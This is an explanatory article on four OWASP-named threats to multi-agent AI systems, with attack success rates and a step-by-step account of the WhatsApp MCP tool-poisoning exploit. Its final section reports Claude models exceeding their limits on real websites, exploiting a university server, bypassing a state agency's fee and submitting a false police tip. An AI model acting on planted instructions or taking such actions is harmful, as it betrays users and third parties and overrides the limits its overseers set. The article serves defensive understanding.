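# Four Security Threats to Multi-Agent AI Systems: Prompt Injection, Tool Misuse, Goal Manipulation and Agent Communication Poisoning

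## How multi-agent systems work and where the four threat names come from

In a multi-agent AI system, several programs, each driven by a large language model, divide a task and pass messages to one another. A language model on its own only produces text. It is called an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and let it choose its own next steps.

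Security specialists use four names for common attacks on these systems. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a model treats as instructions. Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool that the agent has permission to use. Goal manipulation changes the objective or plan that guides an agent over several steps. Agent communication poisoning puts false or hostile content into the messages or shared records that agents rely on. All four appear in guides from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks. A customer who can type into the application has different ways to attack it than a stranger who can only put text on a web page and wait for an agent to read it.

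### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The program around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before its next output. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any output from earlier steps. The model then returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function with stated inputs. The program, not the model, runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer or the program hits a limit on steps or spending.

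Agents plan inside this loop. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents and ways to reduce them, describes agents that make a plan, track it and revise it as results come in, a pattern that developers call ReAct (reason and act). Some agents also critique their earlier steps before choosing the next one. Some developers hard-code the sequence of steps and leave the model to fill in the gaps, while others let the model make every decision based on the conversation. The more the model decides, the more a change in its input can change what the system does.

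A model retains nothing between calls, so agents need memory, which the program supplies to the model again with each call. OWASP distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which the program writes to storage and retrieves in later sessions. Retrieved memories go into the context with everything else, so text that an agent stored in one session can influence a task months later.

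### Orchestrators, specialists and two protocols

In many multi-agent systems one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to the others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research feature this way. A lead agent takes the user's query and delegates to specialised subagents that work in parallel. Each subagent has its own context, so together they can read far more than a single model could. According to passages from Anthropic's account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lead agent first saves its plan to memory so that the plan isn't lost when text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) drops out of the model's context. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries and let agents distract each other with excessive updates.

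Separate contexts also affect security because the lead agent ordinarily sees a subagent's report rather than the web pages the subagent read. If the report omits where a claim came from, the lead agent cannot tell a reputable source from a planted one without going back to look.

Two open protocols standardise the connections. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to link AI applications to tools and data sources, and Google and partners launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to link agents to one another.

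MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. An MCP server lists its tools with a description of each, and the agent's program puts those descriptions into the model's context. The calls are short, and an example in Model Context Protocol (2026), the release notes for the 28 July specification, names the method (a tool call), the tool ("search") and one argument ("otters"). Since that revision, the protocol has kept no session between requests. If a tool has to remember something between calls, the protocol's maintainers advise having it issue an identifier that the model passes back as an argument, so details that were once kept in the connection, hidden from the model, now pass through its context. The method and tool name also appear in the request's headers, where a gateway can check them without opening the rest. This check can stop an agent from calling an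 email tool, but it does not show where an email is going.

A2A handles looser exchanges. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks with no person in between. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it to let its phone assistant, Celia, hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let other agents verify who published a card but not whether the description is accurate or the agent will behave properly.

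The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, because a tool takes structured inputs and behaves predictably, while an agent keeps state, negotiates and is often opaque to its partners. The project does not treat this distinction as strict, since it allows that a remote agent could offer one of its skills as an MCP-style resource, in which case the "tool result" a model reads may be text written by another model.

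### A harmless request, step by step

The A2A Project illustrates the two protocols with the example of a car repair shop run by agents. The example contains no attack, which makes it a convenient way to see where outside text enters a model's context.

1. A customer tells the Shop Manager agent that the car is making a rattling noise. The agent asks for a video, and asks how long fluid has been leaking. The customer's words and video are outside content, and they go straight into the Shop Manager's context.
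2. The Shop Manager, acting as orchestrator, assigns the job to a Mechanic agent. No new outside text arrives, but the assignment repeats or paraphrases what the customer wrote, so the customer's words now reach a second agent.
3. The Mechanic's context holds descriptions of its tools: a diagnostic scanner, a database of repair manuals and a lift. If another company runs one of those tools, that company probably wrote the description, and this is outside text as well.
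4. The Mechanic calls the scanner with the vehicle's identifier and gets back an error code, which leaves little room for anything except an error code. It then looks the code up in the manual and receives a repair procedure in prose. Anyone who can edit the manual can put sentences into the Mechanic's context.
5. The Mechanic has the lift raise the car two metres. Hardly any text comes back from this call. Its importance is that something moves in the physical world on a model's say-so.
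6. The Mechanic needs a part and asks a Parts Supplier agent at another firm whether it has one in stock. The supplier's agent card and its reply both come from outside, and the shop has no control over the model that wrote the reply.

The project's story stops at the parts order. In a working system, the Mechanic would then report to the Shop Manager, which would answer the customer. The Shop Manager may then be relying on the supplier's sentences, attributed to the Mechanic, even though it never contacted the supplier. If the shop stores a summary of the job in long-term memory, those sentences can also reappear in a later job for a different customer.

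### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or requests pass between parties with different authority, so the receiving side should check what comes in. The repair shop has one with the customer, another with the supplier, and one at each tool that somebody else operates. Conventional software enforces these boundaries partly by keeping data separate from instructions. An online shop, for example, treats whatever a customer types into the name field as a name, so that text cannot trigger a refund. In an agent, outside text enters the same context as the owner's instructions. Nothing there firmly separates data from instructions, so the model may act on the text as if the owner had written it.

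The damage then depends on what the agent has authority to do. This problem predates language models. In 1988, engineer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, but ordinary users did not. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output. According to UT Austin's teaching notes, *Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and it used the administrator's authority to do what the user asked.

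OWASP gives a similar example for agents. An agent can query a database and has wider rights there than the person using it. If the agent does not properly check that person's input and credentials, they can trick it into running a query that they could not run themselves. The database accepts the request because it comes from an account with the right to make it. Such mismatches arise easily because agents often work under machine accounts, which may lack the oversight of a human login session.

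In a system with several agents, one agent can also gain another's authority without anyone intending it. John Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a programming assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handoff, the token is accidentally included in the context of an orchestration agent with fewer privileges. An attacker who can reach only the orchestration agent then uses it to make a private code repository public or delete it.

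OWASP recommends giving an agent only the rights it needs and verifying that the user who submitted a request has authority for the action. Verification works well against a malicious user, but it does little when an attacker has planted the instructions in a web page. The check succeeds because the user has the authority, and the system doesn't know the attacker is involved. Narrow rights help against both kinds of attacker, though developers cannot remove rights that the task requires.

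### Where the names and numbers come from

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. OWASP adopted it for its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, which began in 2023. The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, gives prompt injection the code LLM01:2025 (OWASP, 2024). Prompt injection is still first in the current edition, released in early August 2026, followed by sensitive information disclosure and then excessive agency, SC Media reports. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

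It is less clear how far that first place reflects actual harm. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real-world incidents for the new edition, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases of prompt injection. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. The low count might mean that prompt injection is rare in practice, or that victims seldom trace a leak back to a sentence in an email. Either way, the ranking seems to be based more on practitioners' judgement than on the number of recorded incidents.

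The other three names come from OWASP's separate guide to agents, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, published in February 2025 and revised as version 1.1 that December. The revised guide numbers its threats from T1 to T17 and sorts them with six questions about the system under review. Reviewers should consider Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6) if an agent works out its own steps, Tool Misuse (T2) if it acts through tools, and Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) if the system relies on several interacting agents. Of these three, only T12 needs more than one agent; a single assistant with an email account is open to T2 and T6. Prompt injection has no T number because OWASP leaves general weaknesses of language-model applications to the older list, although it describes T6 as an extension of prompt injection to an agent's longer-term reasoning.

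On 9 December OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with new codes starting with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. Goal manipulation became Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and tool misuse became Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02). The nearest successor to agent communication poisoning is Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes version 1.1 of the older guide as synchronised with the new list, so readers will see both sets of codes. The names vary more than the codes. For example, Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 label ASI01 as both Agent Goal Hijack and Agent Behavior Hijack.

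T12 and ASI07 match only loosely. T12 covers false information spreading among agents, while ASI07, in Microsoft's summary, covers attackers exploiting weak authentication or integrity checks to spoof, intercept or manipulate messages. If a properly authenticated agent passes on a falsehood that an attacker planted on a web page, that clearly fits T12, but it fits ASI07 only under the broader definition in Sotiropoulos's slides, which also includes failing to check what messages mean.

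| Threat | Original OWASP code | Agentic Top 10 code | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01:2025 (first again in 2026) | None of its own | Text from an attacker that a model treats as instructions it should follow |
| Tool misuse | T2 | ASI02 | Harmful use of a tool that the agent has permission to use |
| Goal manipulation | T6 | ASI01 | An attacker's change to the objective or plan that guides an agent over several steps |
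| Agent communication poisoning | T12 | ASI07 (nearest match) | False or hostile content in the messages or shared state on which agents rely |

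## How prompt injection works

If someone slips an instruction to order a different part into the repair shop's manual, the Mechanic agent may follow it because of the form in which a model receives text.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved web page become one sequence. Given the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, then the program picks one and the process repeats. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or what authority the writer had.

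The program marks boundaries with separators that label one stretch of text as the developer's and another as a tool result, and training rewards the model for giving the developer's text priority. But the separators are also tokens in the sequence, and they affect the output in the same way as the other tokens. Training makes the model likely to ignore an instruction on a web page, but does not guarantee that it will.

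*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, traces the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust. Developer and user prompts are generally treated as trusted and tool results as untrusted, with training data and searchable document collections somewhere in between. All of these can influence the same model, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. The survey describes a successful attack as winning a competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. This is a reasonable account of what happens inside the model, but it doesn't predict which wording will work.

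A strict separation would also block some legitimate work, because agents often need to take directions from what they read. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. For example, a programming agent should follow a project's configuration file, and a user may ask an agent to check a page and act according to what it finds. The repair procedure in the Mechanic's manual is also a list of instructions, and an agent that refused to follow it would be useless. A model therefore has to pick out the commands in a tool result that serve the user's request, and attackers write commands that appear to do so.

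### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately to fill the blank. The database treats that input as a value whatever it contains, so the protection works even against inputs nobody has thought of yet.

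The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the comparison is dangerous. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, which it does. This looks like SQL injection because the system has executed data as an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'", he writes.

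Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, label the data for it, or try to detect attacks. In David C's view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He worries that someone who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may believe they have installed it, then give the system too much authority. He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, and an "inherently confusable" one. Engineers could have repaired the compiler at Tymshare by making it check whose authority it was using. He sees no such repair for a language model, so he advises limiting what an attacker could gain from confusing it.

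The argument seems right about guarantees, but it doesn't settle how often attacks succeed. A model with no enforced boundary might still resist 999 attacks in 1,000, and one current model does about that well on a fixed set of attacks. But its developer can't promise that the model will resist wording nobody has tried. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

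### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection the attacker's text arrives in the user's input, and in indirect injection it arrives in content that the agent reads while working. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, write the two as formulas, which simplify to probabilities. In a direct attack, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\Pr_{q^t \sim \pi_q}\left[\mathcal{M}(q^t \oplus x^e,\; O,\; T^{+},\; S) = a_m\right]$$

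and in an indirect attack,

$$\Pr_{q^t \sim \pi_q}\left[\mathcal{M}(q^t,\; O \oplus x^e,\; T^{+},\; S) = a_m\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $q^t$ is the user's instruction for the real task. The expression $q^t \sim \pi_q$ means that the testers draw it from a distribution of queries, $\pi_q$.
- $x^e$ is the attacker's text, and $\oplus$ joins it to whatever stands on the left.
- $O$ is the set of observations, meaning what comes back to the agents from their actions, such as tool results.
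- $T^{+}$ is the collection of tools that the agents can use, including those that the attacker adds.
- $S$ is the collection of the agents' system prompts, the standing instructions that define each agent's role.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole multi-agent system, treated as a function that turns these inputs into an action.
- $a_m$ is the malicious action that the attacker wants.
- $\Pr[\ldots]$ is the probability that the statement inside the brackets is true for a query drawn in this way.

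Each formula is therefore an attack success rate, and the two differ only in where $x^e$ appears. A customer who types a hostile instruction into the repair shop's chat changes $q^t$. Someone who edits the repair manual changes $O$ but not the customer's request. An indirect attack can happen at any step, so the Mechanic may have done half the job properly before it reads the planted text.

The formulas describe a somewhat stronger attacker than the usual definition. In TAMAS, the attacker also supplies extra tools, and a direct attack succeeds when an agent calls the attack tool named in the injected text. An attacker who edits a web page usually can't add tools to an agent and must use the ones it already has.

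Kavathekar and colleagues also sort attacks by where the text enters, not by who wrote it. Text that enters through the user's message was usually written by the user, but there are exceptions. If an employee pastes a supplier's email containing malicious instructions into a chat and asks for a summary, the attacker's words arrive inside $q^t$, although the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in themselves. One plausible reason is that a model trained to trust the user's messages more than tool results will extend that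 trust to whatever the user pastes.

### Injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, a different attack that tries to make a model break the safety rules its developer trained into it, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. An injected instruction can look harmless, such as a request that a mail agent forward a message. Mail agents do this routinely, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it little reason to refuse. The request is an attack when it comes from a stranger instead of the mailbox's owner, but the tokens a model receives don't reliably show who made the request.

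The user is also normally the attacker in jailbreaking but a victim in indirect injection, where, as the AI security company Gray Swan points out, the user does nothing wrong and may never notice. The techniques can overlap, because an attacker can put jailbreaking language into a planted web page to get past a model's refusals. But testing a model against one attack is weak evidence of how it handles the other, since it may refuse every request for a weapon and still follow an injected instruction to forward the user's email.

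### From open models to working agents

When Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, the typical case was an application that pasted a user's input after the developer's instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker places the hostile instruction in material that the model retrieves, such as a document or web page. This attacker needs no access to the application.

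Research has changed in the same way. The survey by Wang and colleagues, which includes papers collected until October 2025, has 37 that describe attacks, 17 of them direct and 20 indirect. Earlier attacks mostly targeted bare language models, and some researchers assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters. An attacker with that access can calculate how changing each token would shift the output and adjust the text accordingly. This method is powerful, but nobody outside the company can use it directly on a closed commercial model. Later research focused on agents with memory, browsers or coding tools, which attackers could observe only from outside. Nine of the 37 papers assume white-box access.

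The attackers' aims also changed. The attacker tries to make the system do something other than its task in 30 of the papers, and mainly tries to leak data in only four. In 27, the attacker hides the hostile text from human readers, sometimes in long documents or logs and sometimes in images. These are counts of papers, and many of the agents in them are research set-ups that no customer used, but the conditions are much closer to those the repair shop would face.

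Wang and colleagues also found that 14 of the 37 papers use software to search for effective attack text automatically, while most defence evaluations and benchmarks still use handwritten templates. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that a model is robust, or only that the attacks were weak.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures in its system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results from two quite different tests. Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on 9 November.

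The first test uses a fixed set of attacks from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one of these competitions, in which participants had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. They made more than 272,000 attempts, and at least some succeeded against every model. To build the benchmark, Gray Swan removed duplicate submissions and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen, and they aim to cause harm such as leaking private data or sending money.

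Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, it was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the probability was 4.1% when the agent operated a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest probability among other companies' models, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most fell between 24% and 53%.

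Gray Swan ran the benchmark, which gives it some independence, but Anthropic published this comparison with its own competitors. The Claude models ran without their dedicated injection safeguards, while the other companies' models ran as public services that may have had their own, a difference that would tend to put Claude at a disadvantage. Anthropic also excluded models that had been targets in the competitions, because participants tailor attacks to their targets, which makes those models do worse. The exclusion seems fair, but it means the attacks were not designed for the models being compared.

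The second test puts Claude models against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built to improve with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. All the models below reasoned step by step before answering.

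| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 thus succeeded about once in a thousand attempts on the fixed benchmark and nearly once in ten here. Anthropic calls the second set-up deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually can't practise on their target's exact task, and they might be noticed if they tried 200 times. But Gray Swan did not retrain Shade against the newest models, so a determined attacker with access to Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

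Comparing the two ways of counting in the table also shows that Fable 5.1's weakness must be concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would survive 200 attempts with probability $(1 - 0.0926)^{200}$, or about four in a billion, yet nine scenarios survived. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular task.

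Surprisingly, Fable did much worse than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even though it is the more capable model. The most likely explanation involves a safeguard against misuse. When a classifier judges that a request to Fable touches on hacking or dangerous biology, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on that older model. This can't be true of the Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1 itself produced four of the five breaks Anthropic counted. If it is true of the coding test, the 9.26% largely measures Opus 4.8. Customers would still be exposed, because the same substitution happens in the product.

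OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol had robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, where higher is better, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If these scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded and about one indirect attack in 35. The gap matters for agents because they spend much of their time reading material that their users didn't write. Comparing these scores with Anthropic's figures would also require knowing how many attempts each attacker had and whether the attacks adapted to the model.

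There is less evidence about Google's newest models. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding vulnerabilities that others missed. Its claim still implies that the model had withstood every other benchmark the company knew of. That would be a large improvement on Gemini 3.7 Flash, though without a success rate it's hard to say how large.

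### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

The clearest evidence comes from cases where the reported attack success rate changed but the model did not. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. By then, it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reporting and started counting answers from substitute models.

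Results on the coding test changed much more. In June, Digital Applied (2026) cited an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 from the model's original system card, for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, the model's rate was 9.70% without probes and 2.42% with them. Substitute models may explain much of the rise, and a better-trained attacker could explain some of it. Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Fable 5 on the September test, but comparing its September rate with Fable 5's June rate would make it look over twenty times easier to hijack.

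The success of an injection depends just as much on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% within 200 attempts. A vendor could therefore have truthfully reported a success rate of either 0% or 78.6% for Opus 4.6. Newer Claude models do far better when operating a computer through its screen.

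Tests that allow an attacker only one try can miss a weakness entirely. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach, while the defender starts afresh each time. The attacker's success rate on the first turn alone was between 0% and 1%, so a one-try test would have made the defenders look almost immune, however they fared in later rounds.

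A test that uses many attacks may cover few distinct ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how an automated search can produce thousands of successful texts that are all one attack reworded. In the research it covers, training agents on more of these attacks left them easier to hijack. Small differences in the results can also be noise. When Sonnet 5 ran without step-by-step reasoning, Anthropic recorded an attack success rate of 0.15% without probes and 0.20% with them. These rates represent 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts each, a difference too small to show that the probes did harm.

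A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. At its launch, Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. For its September browser test, Anthropic generated the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. This kind of test measures resistance to old attacks better than resistance to attacks someone might design for the new model.

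A better comparison would test several companies' models against the same adaptive attacker and change one condition at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) does this with 14 models.

Even with a reliable success rate, the expected number of hijacked agents depends on how many are targeted. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would hijack one agent on average. But if all the agents run the same model, their failures are unlikely to be independent, so the attacker may well hijack either none of them or a great many.

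## How permitted tools are turned to harmful use

A hijacked agent can do damage only through its tools. It can send an email, change a booking or delete a file because a developer gave it functions that do these things, and it may have permission for every call it makes.

### The permission condition

OWASP defines tool misuse (T2) as attackers manipulating an agent into abusing its authorised tools "while staying within granted permissions". This condition separates tool misuse from two related threats in the same guide. In privilege compromise (T3), an attacker exploits a weakness in permission management to give the agent access it was not meant to have. For example, an attacker might persuade an agent to switch on temporary administrator rights for "troubleshooting", then use a misconfiguration to keep them. In unexpected code execution (T11), the harm comes from code that the agent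 writes or runs, such as a set-up script with hidden commands that extract secrets and disable logging.

Distinguishing tool misuse from privilege compromise helps an investigator. A privilege compromise involves a wrong permission setting that an administrator can correct, whereas tool misuse can occur even when every setting is exactly what the developer intended.

The boundary between tool misuse and code execution is less clear. In one of OWASP's tool-misuse scenarios, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent run a malicious command through a shell tool, which is also code execution. A shell tool runs any command the agent gives it, so an agent with permission to use one can do almost anything its account allows. The condition that the use be permitted therefore rules out very little. It rules out much more for a narrow tool, such as the repair shop's diagnostic scanner.

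### Tool, arguments and sequence

For each tool call, an agent chooses a tool and the arguments, or values, to pass to it. Over a whole task, it also decides which calls to make and in what order. Any of these decisions can go wrong even when the agent stays within its permissions.

An agent chooses a tool largely by comparing the task with the tool names and descriptions in its context. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, points out that such tools need no software exploit to run. An attacker writes a name and description that make a tool look useful, a user installs it, and the agent selects it during an ordinary task. This is tool misuse only in a loose sense, because the tool itself is hostile. The term better fits an agent that makes a bad choice among legitimate tools, which can happen when developers give it tools the job doesn't need. The security vendor Adversa AI gives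 the example of a summarising agent that can delete files.

An agent can do as much harm by passing the wrong arguments to a permitted tool as by calling the wrong tool. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker manipulates a booking agent's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. The agent is allowed to book seats and 500 is a valid number, so the booking system has no obvious basis for rejecting the call. The same call would be correct for a conference organiser. Whether it is harmful depends on what the customer asked for, which the booking system may never receive.

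An agent can't always tell from a user's request whether a tool call is safe. *SafeToolBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models recognise unsafe tool use before it happens, includes a user who asks an agent to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Downloading the report and messaging colleagues are each fine on their own. The risk comes from sending this document to these recipients, which the user may have intended or may have done by picking the wrong group.

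In OWASP's example of a harmful sequence of tool calls, a customer service agent needs to look up customer records to answer questions and to send confirmations by email. An attacker gets the agent to extract the records of high-value customers and then email them out. Neither tool leaks data to an outsider by itself, but together they can send customer records to any email address. Splitting the tools between two agents doesn't necessarily prevent this, because an orchestrator may pass the lookup results to the agent that sends email.

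This makes it hard to approve tools one at a time. A reviewer who checks 20 tools makes 20 decisions, but those tools can form 380 ordered pairs ($20 \times 19$) and 6,840 ordered triples. Most combinations are harmless, and some are the reason for building the agent. Repeating a permitted action can also cause harm. OWASP describes a document-processing agent that an attacker tricks into producing malicious documents and sending them out in bulk, though sending one document is routine.

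### When a tool's description misleads the agent

The description of an MCP tool enters the model's context even if the agent never calls the tool. On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that an attacker could put instructions in the description, which it called a tool poisoning attack. Six days later the company published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

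The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to two MCP servers. One was a trusted connector that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The next time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description, and Cursor did not tell the user about the change.

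The new description contained false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. When the user next asked the agent to send one, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and attached the user's chat history. It never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Invariant Labs notes that isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the agent reading the description. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, since the agent had legitimate access to the messages.

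The user still had to confirm the outgoing message. But the confirmation box showed the recipient only as a phone number, which people who rely on their contact list may not recognise, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen text. The agent had chosen the correct tool for the request but given it the wrong arguments, so a check on the tool's name would have allowed the call.

On 9 April, Invariant Labs added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to know the target's phone number and send a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed recent chats, the message entered its context and caused it to leak information about the user's contacts. The researchers found this harder than the first attack and had to adapt the message to the surrounding text. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more weight than tool results, partly because of how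 developers train them to rank instructions.

If that is right, a hostile tool description gives an attacker a stronger position than a hostile message does, but it is harder to plant because someone has to install the tool. The demonstration doesn't show how often either attack would work, because Invariant Labs reported successes but no success rate. The company also sells protection for agents, and both the editor and its models have changed since the demonstration.

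OWASP covers misleading tool descriptions under another code, protocol abuse (T16), although the scenario's title begins with "Tool Misuse". In that scenario, an agent finds a tool with an overly broad description in a shared registry, calls it under false assumptions and leaks data. The choice of code seems to depend on whether a reviewer focuses on the connection or the harmful call.

### Harm without an attacker

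Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several cases in which Claude models took harmful or unauthorised actions on real websites, though no attacker had told them to. Anthropic sorted the actions into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to escape limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

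According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description of a suspect, and submitted the form without a name or contact details. The tip was marked as spam, and the department did not pass it on for investigation.

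This case involved no attacker, but it otherwise fits OWASP's permission condition well. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, and this form was open to the public. The harm came from the model's input, an invented sighting in a field meant for real ones.

In other cases in the report, whether the agent misused a permitted tool depends on whose permission counts. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, used the script to obtain the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying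 the required fee. Anthropic had given these models tools that could reach the internet, but the university had not offered control of its server, and the agency had not waived its fee. From the university's and the agency's perspectives, these cases look more like privilege compromise. OWASP's wording works best when one organisation owns both the agent and every system it uses.

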